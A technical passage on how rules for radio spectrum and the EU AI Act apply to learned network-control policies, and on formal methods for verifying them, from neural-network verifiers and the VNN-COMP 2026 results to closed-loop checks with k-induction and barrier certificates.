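A policy that never receives the application's identity satisfies this automatically. It may still treat applications differently, because traffic patterns reveal a lot about them. CMARS, for example, has separate inputs for constant-rate and variable-rate traffic. The regulation allows different treatment for categories of traffic with objectively different technical needs, so a lawyer has to decide whether that distinction is acceptable.

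The regulation also permits specialised services, which could include a slice for control traffic, if they do not harm the general quality of internet access. An operator can make this condition checkable by reserving a minimum number of resource blocks for ordinary internet users, but the regulation does not specify the number. The US has had no comparable federal duty since a court struck down the FCC's net-neutrality rules in January 2025.

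### Wording that needs a human decision first

International radio law defines harmful interference as interference that endangers a safety service or "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" another lawful radio service. A verifier cannot check this definition as written, because "seriously" sets no measurable threshold. Zhao and Sadler argue that a usable interference limit has to fix at least two numbers, the highest interference power η that a protected receiver may experience and the highest allowed probability ζ of exceeding it. If ζ were zero, nobody could share the band, because radios that look for free channels sometimes make mistakes.

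The property must also specify whether the probability is measured over all time or only over the time when the protected receiver is active. Suppose the receiver is active 5% of the time and ζ is 1%. If the 1% applies to all time, interference could ruin a fifth of the receiver's active time. If it applies only to active time, the limit is twenty times stricter. Zhao and Sadler add that the limit should apply to all the sharing users together, while each device needs its own limit. Converting the shared limit into a limit for one device depends on where the others are and how much they transmit.

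Regulators have made such decisions for particular bands. The FCC protects fixed microwave links at 6 GHz by requiring the coordination database to keep interference at least 6 decibels below the receiver's noise, or at most about a quarter of the noise power. An engineer can verify that a system meets this limit, but not whether the limit is the right one.

The EU AI Act poses the same problem. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the systems it classes as high-risk. Official technical standards are supposed to specify what this means, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, an operator that wants to prove robustness must itself choose how large a disturbance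 to consider and how much the output may change, and justify both choices.

### Machine-readable spectrum rules

For about twenty years, researchers have worked on software that applies spectrum rules. Zhao and Sadler describe an early policy reasoner, a program that receives a radio's proposed transmission and returns "yes", "no" or "yes with constraints", such as a maximum power or duration. For a learned policy, each result corresponds to a set A(x) of permitted actions, and the property to prove is that π(x) always lies in A(x). Keeping the rules separate from the radio makes them easier to replace. Zhao and Sadler also warn that changing rules would complicate device certification and that rules could conflict.

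In *A Semantic Framework for Enabling Radio Spectrum Policy Management and Evaluation*, Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2020) encoded about 165 policies from the US government's spectrum manual. Domain experts first rewrote each rule by hand as an if-then statement. The team then expressed it in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of devices, places and frequencies that a general-purpose reasoner can use. The possible results are permit, deny, or permit with obligations.

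One example is rule US91, which covers 1,755 to 1,780 MHz. A certain type of military radio may transmit in this band at six listed sites, including Fort Irwin and White Sands. If a request comes from anywhere else, the framework finds no rule that permits it, denies it by default and reports the location as the reason. A spectrum manager can add a local rule with higher precedence, such as one forbidding transmissions on a particular day between 11:00 and 17:00. The framework then denies any request that overlaps those hours.

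The framework stores most obligations as text, so it can report that a radio must coordinate with others first but cannot check whether the radio has done so. It also lets users create overlapping rules with equal precedence, which leaves A(x) undefined where the rules disagree. The framework had to split requests across processor cores to answer within 10 seconds, which is fast enough for planning an exercise but far too slow for an xApp.

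Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri (2026), in *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement*, go from answering requests to enforcing limits. Their prototype, SPECTRA-GOV, adds up the interference that all operators cause at each protected receiver:

I = Σ Gᵢ · Pᵢ, over all operators i whose frequencies overlap the receiver's,

where Pᵢ is an operator's power and Gᵢ the fraction that reaches the receiver. The total must stay below the receiver's limit minus a safety margin. If it does not, the program suspends the largest contributors one after another until the rest comply. It records each operator's contribution and the reason for each suspension.

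In simulations with strongly overlapping frequencies, this method protected every receiver and gave access to 89% of operators. A simpler method, which refuses all operators when total interference is too high, scored 99.91% for protection and 99.53% for access. The comparison is doubtful because when the researchers cut the interference limits to a tenth, the simpler method's reported protection was 0%, even though it refused all operators and so allowed no interference. The score apparently counts the cases in which the method had to intervene.

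The prototype shows that software can apply limits on frequency, power and location consistently and record why it suspended someone. The researchers changed the rules in seven ways, for example by moving a protected site, and each time the decisions changed in the expected direction. These tests did not cover rules that expire, rules that conflict or differences between service classes. The interference limits are made-up reference values and the model of radio propagation is simplified, so the protection rates do not carry over to real radars or railways. Checking and deciding took 1.7 milliseconds for 500 operators on a single computer, with no network delay included.

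An earlier version of SPECTRA-GOV shows how coded rules can go wrong. It calculated distances by combining degrees of latitude and longitude with altitude as if they were in the same unit. It also reported 100% protection in scenarios where, by design, no operator deliberately used a protected frequency. Even a valid proof against that version would have been useless, because the rule had been translated into code incorrectly.

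### Changing a deployed controller under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes the term "critical digital infrastructure" from a directive on critical entities, whose list includes providers of public communications networks. A public mobile network can therefore qualify, but a factory's private network normally would not.

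Whether a learned radio policy is a safety component is harder to settle. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems used only for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation unrelated to safety. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that divides capacity among video users is clearly excluded, while one that serves remotely driven vehicles with no local fallback seems to qualify.

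Recital 55 of the original Act, which DATUREX reprints, supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A network cannot function without something that allocates its capacity. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not override its articles, so the question remains open.

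The amendment also postponed the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include radio equipment. The obligations for regulated products will rarely apply to a base station. They apply only if the product needs an outside assessment, and under the amendment an assessment needed only because of spectrum or electromagnetic interference does not count.

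Once the obligations apply, the provider must show that a high-risk system complies before putting it into service. For critical infrastructure this is a self-assessment. An operator that trains its own policy is itself the provider. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if two conditions hold:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment;
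- it affects the system's compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

The Act's most important provision for frequent policy updates applies to systems that continue to learn in service. It expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A provider could document a plan such as "retrain monthly on new traffic logs, keep the inputs and actions the same, and release a version only if it provably satisfies these properties over this operating region". Updates within the plan would then need no new assessment. The Act does not require a proof, and a provider could specify a test instead, but a proof gives the plan a definite boundary. Giving CMARS more allocations to choose from or using the policy for a new kind of service would fall outside this plan.

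An operator that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk policy becomes its provider. The vendor must then give the operator technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing and validation. A proof usually requires the exact weights, but the amended text does not specify whether this access includes them.

Systems already in service when the obligations begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union regulation's recitals, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. It is unclear from the recitals whether new weights in an unchanged architecture count as a design change. If new weights do not count, an operator could put a policy into service in November 2027 and keep retraining it for years under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

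### Software changes in radio equipment

Radio-equipment law is older and regulates transmitters rather than AI. In the US, a manufacturer gets authorisation for a device with stated characteristics. For software-defined radios, the FCC requires a new filing if changed software takes the frequency range, modulation type or maximum power outside the approved parameters, or changes the circumstances under which the transmitter complies with the rules. The manufacturer must submit test results, including for radio-frequency exposure, and may not load the software until the FCC accepts the change.

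Under this wording, a policy update that only chooses among approved frequencies and powers needs no filing. Proving that the policy's actions always stay inside the approved set is therefore useful legally as well as technically, though a small trusted program that enforces the limits can serve the same purpose. An update that takes over the radar-avoidance logic is different because that logic helps determine the circumstances under which the device may transmit.

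The EU's Radio Equipment Directive requires equipment to use spectrum efficiently to avoid harmful interference. Manufacturers must account for design changes when keeping a product line compliant. A stricter rule in the directive would require equipment to accept only software that has been shown to comply in combination with that equipment. This rule applies only to classes of equipment that the European Commission names in a separate act, and it had named none by the end of 2025.

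## Proving a property of a single decision

A verifier can check a property such as the floor π(x) ≥ b(x) one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes such a check with a neural network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of bad outputs. The property fails if X contains a counterexample, which is an input x with f(x) in Y. Otherwise, it holds throughout X.

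For a policy that picks the highest-scoring action, Y has to be defined by comparing scores. CMARS, the slice allocator with 19 inputs, chooses the allocation with the largest score, so "fewer than 10 blocks" covers ten cases, one for each allocation from 0 to 9 that could score highest. Each case is a list of linear inequalities between scores, and an engineer can check the cases separately. If the floor rises when the signal weakens, the engineer checks for each allocation k whether some x in X gives k the largest score while b(x) > k.

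A network with one input is enough to show how verifiers work. Suppose that a slice's share of capacity depends on its demand d, which lies between 0 and 1:

share = 0.3 + ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5),

where ReLU(v) = max(0, v) is the function that the hidden layers of CMARS use. A neuron is active when v is positive, and then passes v on. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. The slice must always get at least 0.25, so X is the interval from 0 to 1 and Y contains all shares below 0.25.

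The floor holds because the share increases from 0.3 to 0.8 as demand rises to 0.5, and stays at 0.8 for higher demand. A graph is enough to check this, but a function with 19 inputs cannot be graphed.

### Bounds on the output

Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Here ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(d − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5. The lowest share that these ranges allow is 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the floor. The share never falls below −0.2, so the bound is correct, but it is loose because it combines a demand of 0 in one neuron with a demand of 1 in the other, although both neurons receive the same demand.

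Linear bounds avoid this by keeping d in the formula. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(d) equals d, and ReLU(d − 0.5) never rises above the straight line 0.5d, which joins its two end values. So

share ≥ 0.3 + d − 0.5d = 0.3 + 0.5d ≥ 0.3,

and this proves the floor in one pass.

Bounding the share from above requires a line below ReLU(d − 0.5). Any line α(d − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 works, and it gives an upper bound of 1.3 − 0.5α. The bound is 1.3 when α = 0 and 0.8, the true maximum, when α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes throughout a network by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

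Linear bounds are still loose in places. At d = 0.5 the lower line gives 0.55, while the true share is 0.8. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's loose bounds, so the gaps tend to grow. If the final range overlaps Y, the verifier produces neither a proof nor a counterexample. This happened with about half of the traffic samples that Parra-Ullauri and colleagues tested.

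### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the region and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound. Splitting the toy example at d = 0.5 makes even interval arithmetic good enough:

- For d from 0 to 0.5, ReLU(d − 0.5) is 0, so the share is at least 0.3.
- For d from 0.5 to 1, ReLU(d) is at least 0.5 and ReLU(d − 0.5) at most 0.5, so the share is again at least 0.3.

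Both parts are above 0.25, which completes the proof. In a larger problem, the verifier proves the parts it can and keeps splitting the others until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear formulas) gives the exact answer. This makes the method complete, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The version of CMARS with two hidden layers has 64 such neurons, giving up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. It is not obvious that splitting inputs takes less computation, because halving each of the 19 inputs once produces 524,288 parts.

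Verifiers work in practice because they rarely need to check most of these cases. Some neurons, like ReLU(d) above, cannot change state anywhere in the region, and a good bound can settle a case while many neurons are still undecided. Zangooei and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN did better on their queries when it split inputs rather than neurons.

### Mixed-integer programming and SMT

General-purpose optimisers can solve the same problem if each undecided neuron gets a yes-or-no variable. For y = ReLU(d − 0.5), with d between 0 and 1, the constraints are

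y ≥ 0,  y ≥ d − 0.5,  y ≤ 0.5b,  y ≤ d − 0.5b,  b = 0 or 1.

If b = 1, the constraints force y = d − 0.5. If b = 0, they force y = 0 and d ≤ 0.5. A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi then minimises 0.3 + d − y and finds a minimum of 0.3.

The solver starts by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then limit y to at most 0.5d, the same line as before, and the solver branches on b only if this bound is too weak. Someone who doesn't know the range of the neuron's input can replace the constants in the constraints with a very large number, say 1,000, and the constraints stay correct. But with b free between 0 and 1, y could then reach about 500, and the first bound would be too loose to be useful. Zangooei and colleagues therefore ran bound propagation before passing each query to Gurobi.

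SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted this approach to neural networks. Its procedure assumes that a violation exists and searches for one. It uses separate variables for each neuron's input and output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the value the input implies.

In the toy example, the assumed share of at most 0.25 requires y ≥ d + 0.05. The values d = 0 and y = 0.05 satisfy this, but the neuron's input is then −0.5, so y should be 0. Setting y to 0 raises the share to 0.3, which is above the assumed limit. Such repairs can repeat endlessly, so after several attempts on one neuron, Reluplex splits it into two cases. The share is at least 0.3 if the neuron is inactive and exactly 0.8 if it is active. Both contradict the assumption that the share is at most 0.25,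 so there is no violation.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classifies Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound. The three solver families therefore differ mainly in how they compute bounds and what they split.

Verification tools have become much faster. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons. Some of those queries took days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties, checked some of them on more of the networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each of the resulting 186 queries.

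### Why some networks stay hard

Faster tools have not removed the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three terms of a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute "not x" as 1 − x. Then

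c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up c over all the clauses, and the question for the verifier is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1. A second output can enforce this by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. (Katz and colleagues use a different expression, which as printed also allows values between 0 and 1.) An input that makes the first output large enough and keeps the second at 0 satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

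Keeping a network narrow doesn't generally make it easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one input and only four neurons per layer if they can be deep, though it becomes easy with one neuron per layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, as the number of inputs grows, no method can do much better in the worst case than enumerating the network's linear pieces by brute force. This matters for radio control because each extra measurement a policy uses is another input.

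These results concern the hardest networks to verify that anyone can construct. A policy trained to allocate resource blocks may be far easier to verify, and only experiments can show whether it is.

### Wrong answers and rounding

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The 2026 competition compared 13 tools, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, whose code was written by AI from its developers' instructions, came second and settled 3,108. Eight tools made at least one error, either giving a wrong answer or reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, made 955 such errors, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94, and α,β-CROWN made one.

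A wrong "safe" verdict is harder to catch than a false report of a violation. An engineer can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a "safe" verdict comes with no such input to test. A wrong "safe" is also the error that lets a bad policy into service. One of the competition's benchmarks therefore encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT formulas as networks, so that the organisers know every correct answer in advance. Another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods tend to miss. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues would like to require a checkable proof with every "safe" verdict. Until then, running a second, independent solver is a sensible precaution.

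Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a deployed network computes with a limited number of digits. In the toy example, the proved minimum of 0.3 is 0.05 above the floor, a margin far larger than any rounding error. But if a policy picks the allocation with the largest score, rounding can change its choice when two scores are nearly equal. An engineer can allow for this by treating every allocation whose score is within a small tolerance of the largest as one the policy might choose.

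### Comparing two copies of a policy

Most earlier work on verifying network controllers checked point properties. The engineer picks one input and the action expected there, and the verifier checks that small changes to that input do not produce a bad action. For example, Pensieve, the video-streaming agent, must not choose the highest picture quality when the buffer is nearly empty and the throughput has a particular low value. These checks are usually quick, but each covers only inputs near one point. Somebody also has to choose the points, because reinforcement learning lacks the labelled data set that supplies inputs and correct answers in supervised learning.

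Zangooei and colleagues check symbolic properties instead, in which x can be any input in the region. The expected action is then unknown too, so their framework, diffRL, compares two copies of the same network. One copy receives x and the other x + s, and the solver looks for values of x and s that make the two actions differ too much. For CMARS, whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, no input may change by more than 0.01. The framework checks three properties:

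| Property | Permitted change | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contention | Demand from other slices rises | The slice's allocation rises too much |
| Channel compensation | The slice's signal quality falls | Its allocation falls too much |
| Robustness | Any input moves either way | Its allocation changes too much in either direction |

The remaining difficulty is the argmax, the step that picks the largest score, because specialised verifiers do not accept it directly. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) encoded it with extra yes-or-no variables, one for each allocation. Of the tools they considered, only Gurobi accepted such variables. It took 0.87 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but wider layers took prohibitively long, up to hours.

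diffRL removes the argmax by going through the possible results one pair at a time. For each pair of allocations i and j that are too far apart, it generates one query:

Is there an x in X and a permitted s such that i has the largest score in the first copy and j has the largest score in the second?

"i has the largest score" means that i's score is at least as large as each of the others. With 15 allocations, this requires 14 linear inequalities per copy, which any of the solvers can handle. Splitting the property into queries does not change the result, because the property fails exactly when at least one of the queries has a solution.

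The number of queries follows from the tolerance, which is 8 blocks for the versions with 15 allocations and 16 blocks for those with 30. With 15 allocations, there are 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 pairs in which the second allocation is at least 8 higher than the first. With 30, there are 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 pairs at least 16 apart. Contention and channel compensation each need this many queries, and robustness needs twice as many because it covers both directions. (The counts imply that a change of exactly 8 blocks is already a violation, although the written definition says "more than" the tolerance.)

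Standard tools are starting to support this kind of question. Earlier versions of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, could not refer to two copies of a network, so users first had to combine both copies into one large network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds support for multiple networks and for applying a network more than once.

### Results for CMARS

Zangooei and colleagues ran every query on three solvers, allowing each solver 600 seconds per query: Marabou, an SMT solver descended from Reluplex; Gurobi, with the mixed-integer encoding; and α,β-CROWN. A query counts as safe if the solver proves that the pair cannot occur, and as unsafe if it finds an input that produces the pair. The table gives the results for robustness as safe / unsafe / undecided.

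| Hidden layers | Allocations | Queries | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 56 | 12 / 13 / 31 | 42 / 14 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 210 | 110 / 1 / 94 | 208 / 2 / 0 | 208 / 0 / 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 56 | 0 / 41 / 15 | 0 / 24 / 32 | 0 / 17 / 39 |
| 3 | 30 | 210 | 169 / 4 / 37 | 189 / 4 / 17 | 186 / 2 / 22 |

Marabou's counts in the second row add up to only 205 in the published chart. The chart also contradicts the text on the last row, where α,β-CROWN finishes every query according to the text.

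No version of CMARS is robust in this sense, since each has at least one unsafe pair. All four versions also violate contention and channel compensation. For each of these properties, Gurobi found 7 unsafe pairs out of 28 in the two-layer version with 15 allocations, and 1 out of 105 in the one with 30 allocations.

Gurobi was the only solver to settle every query for the two-layer versions, but it ran out of time on some queries for the three-layer versions. The three-layer version with 15 allocations was by far the worst policy, and no solver proved a single pair safe for it. Marabou, the weakest solver on the two-layer versions, found the most violations for this policy, with 41 against Gurobi's 24, so Gurobi missed at least 17 of the violations Marabou found.

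Marzari and colleagues found a different ranking in their own benchmarks, which included policies for aircraft, a balancing pole and a simulated lunar lander. Bound propagation consistently did better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Much of the difference is probably due to the queries. Theirs concerned sensor noise around given states, and bounds are tight over such small regions, whereas each CMARS query covers a wide range of inputs and two copies of the network. It makes sense to run several solvers, because they often fail on different queries. Two solvers could be used on the larger of two Pensieve networks, and for about 60% of the queries that at least one of them settled, the other timed out.

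A CMARS version with 30 allocations needs 420 queries for the three properties. If each query used the full 600-second time limit, running them one after another would take 70 hours, though they are independent and can run in parallel. The queries must be repeated for every retrained version, since retraining can make a safe pair unsafe.

A smaller region makes the problem easier, but it can also exclude the inputs where a property fails. Aurora, which controls internet sending rates, is an example. Its action is a continuous number, so diffRL needs no pairs and compares the two outputs directly. When each input was restricted to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three of Aurora's properties. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three, while the other two solvers ran out of time. Aurora has nine inputs, so 70% of each range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the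 possible combinations. A claim that a policy is "verified for 70% of the input range" can therefore be true even when most combinations have not been verified.

### From 3 blocks to 29

The jump from 3 blocks to 29 occurs in the two-layer version with 30 allocations, when few devices are active and the slice has had no recent violations of its service-level agreement. An input change of at most 0.001 causes it, which is a tenth of the change the property permits.

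Measurement noise could easily be this large. The allocation might then alternate between 3 blocks and 29 while nothing in the cell really changes, taking capacity from other slices each time it rises. The network's design doesn't prevent such a jump, because each allocation has its own score and the output layer contains no information that 29 is closer to 28 than to 3.

Judging by the query counts, all the failures that Gurobi found in this version seem to come from one boundary, between allocating 3 blocks and allocating 29, which is useful to know before retraining. Robustness is symmetric, so if one small change moves the allocation from 3 to 29, the reverse change moves it back. Gurobi found exactly two unsafe pairs for robustness, which are almost certainly this jump in its two directions. The changes allowed under contention and channel compensation are also allowed under robustness,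 so the one violation of each must involve the same jump.

The count of 208 safe pairs out of 210 is a poor measure of quality, because a pair is safe if the policy never chooses one of its two allocations. A policy that only allocated 3 blocks or 29 would also have at least 208 safe pairs. Zangooei and colleagues describe the versions with 30 allocations as the most compliant. Those versions do have the highest proportions of safe pairs, but those proportions do not measure how often a violation would occur in service.

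A counterexample in the version with 15 allocations looks more dangerous for control traffic. Queues are about half full, many devices are active and the slice has already had some violations. A change of at most 0.01 in the inputs cuts the slice's allocation from 9 blocks to 1. The score for 9 blocks falls from 0.705 to −0.018, a drop too large for rounding error to explain the switch.

A counterexample is a single point, and an engineer will want to know how large the unsafe region around it is. Methods can map all the inputs that lead to bad outputs, but they take a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds for a small aircraft policy, while an approximate one called PREMAP found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. Such a map would show whether the jump affects a narrow range of conditions or a state the cell is in every night.

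### What a useless policy can satisfy

A policy that always allocates the same number of blocks would pass all 420 queries, so Zangooei and colleagues recommend the properties as safety checks for policies that already earn good rewards in training. This is reasonable, but a policy can earn good average rewards and still ignore its inputs in some rare part of the region, where a proof would be most valuable.

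Requiring the allocation to stay between the floor b(x) and a ceiling, the number of free blocks, closes much of this gap. A constant policy can satisfy both limits only if the highest floor in the region is no greater than the lowest ceiling. If the slice needs 10 blocks when its signal is weak and only 5 are free when the cell is busy, no constant policy can satisfy both. The region must then exclude inputs where both conditions hold, because no policy could satisfy both limits there. These checks need one copy of the network instead of two, so they should be easier than the queries above. Zangooei and colleagues did not try them on CMARS.

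The tolerance also allows bad behaviour. The version with 15 allocations may lose up to 7 blocks when the measured signal quality drops by 0.01. If the measured quality drops by 0.01 twice in a row, the policy can go from 14 blocks to none without violating channel compensation at either step.

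## Proving a property of the network over time

A policy can pass every check on its individual decisions and still let the service fail, because each action changes the network state on which the policy bases its next decision. If a slice gets too few resource blocks now, its queue will be longer next time. A proof about service over time therefore has to cover the policy and the network together as a closed loop.

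Suppose that one slice's packets wait in a queue and that each resource block carries one packet. In every interval, the base station sends one waiting packet per allocated block, and then up to 4 new packets arrive. The policy allocates 5 blocks if the last report showed at least 6 packets waiting, and 3 blocks otherwise. Reports are one interval old. If q is the number of waiting packets, m the last report, u the allocation and a the number of arrivals, the loop is

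u = 5 if m ≥ 6, otherwise u = 3,
q′ = max(q − u, 0) + a, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 4,
m′ = q.

The queue starts empty and must never exceed 7 packets, because packets further back would arrive too late.

Suppose retraining moves the policy's threshold from 6 to 7. The policy still allocates at least 3 blocks for every input, and a queue of 3 or more packets still grows by at most one packet per interval. But over five busy intervals, an empty queue now grows to 4, 5, 6, 7 and then 8 packets. When 7 packets are waiting, the policy is acting on a report of 6, so it allocates only 3 blocks. With the old threshold, it would have allocated 5, and the queue would have shrunk.

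### Bounded model checking and induction

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. The verifier makes k copies of the policy, connects them through the equations for the network, and passes the result to the same kind of solver used for single decisions. For the retrained policy, it finds no violation in the first four steps but finds the overflow in the fifth. For the original policy, it finds no violation at any k, but a search of k steps cannot rule out a violation at step k + 1.

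Induction can close this gap. The verifier no longer requires the run to start with an empty queue and checks whether any safe state can lead to an unsafe one. The original policy fails this check because, when 7 packets are waiting and the last report was 0, it allocates 3 blocks and the queue can reach 8. This counterexample is spurious, because a queue that was empty one interval ago cannot hold 7 packets now.

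k-induction rules out such cases by considering k safe situations in a row. With k = 2, a queue of 7 must have held at least 6 packets in the previous interval. The last report is then at least 6, the policy allocates 5 blocks, and the queue falls to 6 or fewer. A queue of 6 or fewer cannot grow beyond 7 in one interval. Together with a check of the first steps from the empty queue, this proves that the queue never exceeds 7, however long the network runs.

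whiRL 1.0, an early tool for verifying learned network controllers, used bounded model checking and could find violations but rarely prove their absence. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. One test case was a version of Aurora with 30 inputs (three statistics for each of the last ten decisions) and one hidden layer of 48 neurons.

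They proved two liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens:

- If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

For liveness, the solver proves that the good event occurs at least once in any k consecutive situations. The second proof therefore also gives a deadline, since at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate. The difference in solving time shows how quickly it can grow with k, even though five copies of this network have only 240 hidden neurons.

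A safety property states that something bad never happens. whiRL 1.0 had already found that Aurora violated one such property, because it could lower its rate even when its whole history showed excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues then used repeated queries to bound the size of this unwanted decrease. They also trained several more copies of Aurora on the same data to similar rewards and looked for poor conditions in which each copy failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest recent congestion reading was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute level mattered. An operator who compares only rewards would miss this difference.

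whiRL's model of the network is loose. Consecutive inputs must agree on the nine past decisions they share, but the newest observation can take any value that the property's conditions allow. The proofs therefore do not depend on an accurate network simulator. A bound on a queue needs more, because it has to relate the allocation to the number of packets sent.

### Reachable sets

A different approach tracks all possible situations forward in time at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the usual procedure, in which the verifier treats the policy and the network equations as one function, bounds its output over the current set of situations, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the verifier computes a somewhat larger set that contains the exact one. If none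 of the computed sets contains an unsafe situation, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

The excess can accumulate. In the queue example, after four intervals q lies between 0 and 7 and m between 0 and 6. A verifier that stores only these two ranges also allows q = 7 with m = 0, so it calculates that the queue may reach 8 in the next interval, although the true maximum is 7. Tracking which reports can occur with which queue lengths removes the error but takes more computation.

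Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extended branch and bound to closed loops in *Closing the Loop*. Their tool, CLIPPER, can split the range of a neuron or of an intermediate state, such as the queue length after ten steps. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with up to 12 state variables and 50 steps. The requirement is false in four of them. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, including an adaptive cruise control problem with six state variables, which it proved in half a second. No tool in the comparison could prove the remaining two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task with only four.

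For an xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds, fifty steps cover only five seconds. A longer guarantee needs an extra argument, for example that the last set of states lies inside the first, so the same reasoning can be repeated.

### Certificates

A certificate replaces many steps with a condition on one step. It is a function V that assigns a number to every situation. For the queue, let V be the number of waiting packets, minus 1 if the last report was at least 6. Three facts prove the requirement for the original policy:

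- V is 0 at the start.
- V is at least 7 whenever more than 7 packets are waiting.
- If V is at most 6 now, it is at most 6 in the next interval.

V can therefore never reach 7. Such a function is a barrier certificate. A Lyapunov function must instead keep falling until the system reaches its goal, so it proves liveness.

The difficulty is finding V. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as V for a spacecraft that had to dock without exceeding a speed limit. The situation consisted of two position coordinates and two velocities. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two of 30. With x′ as the situation that follows x, the certificate had to satisfy

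The function V must satisfy V(x) ≤ β in every starting situation and V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe one, with α > β, and V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε > 0 whenever V(x) ≤ β and x is not yet at the goal.

If V is also bounded below, the spacecraft must reach the goal in finitely many steps without passing through an unsafe state.

In testing, one controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them, which showed why a proof was worth having. Unrolling the loop was impractical because docking took at least 50 steps on average, and the spiral paths made induction difficult.

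Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together, used the solver Marabou to search for violations, added points near each violation to the training data and repeated the process. With the standard form of certificate, only one attempt succeeded within the 12-hour limit, and it covered the smallest starting area. Setting the value of V by hand in the goal and unsafe areas made the method work for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction. A chain of five controllers and certificates, each leading into the area covered by the previous one, extended this to 11 metres. Training and verification took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

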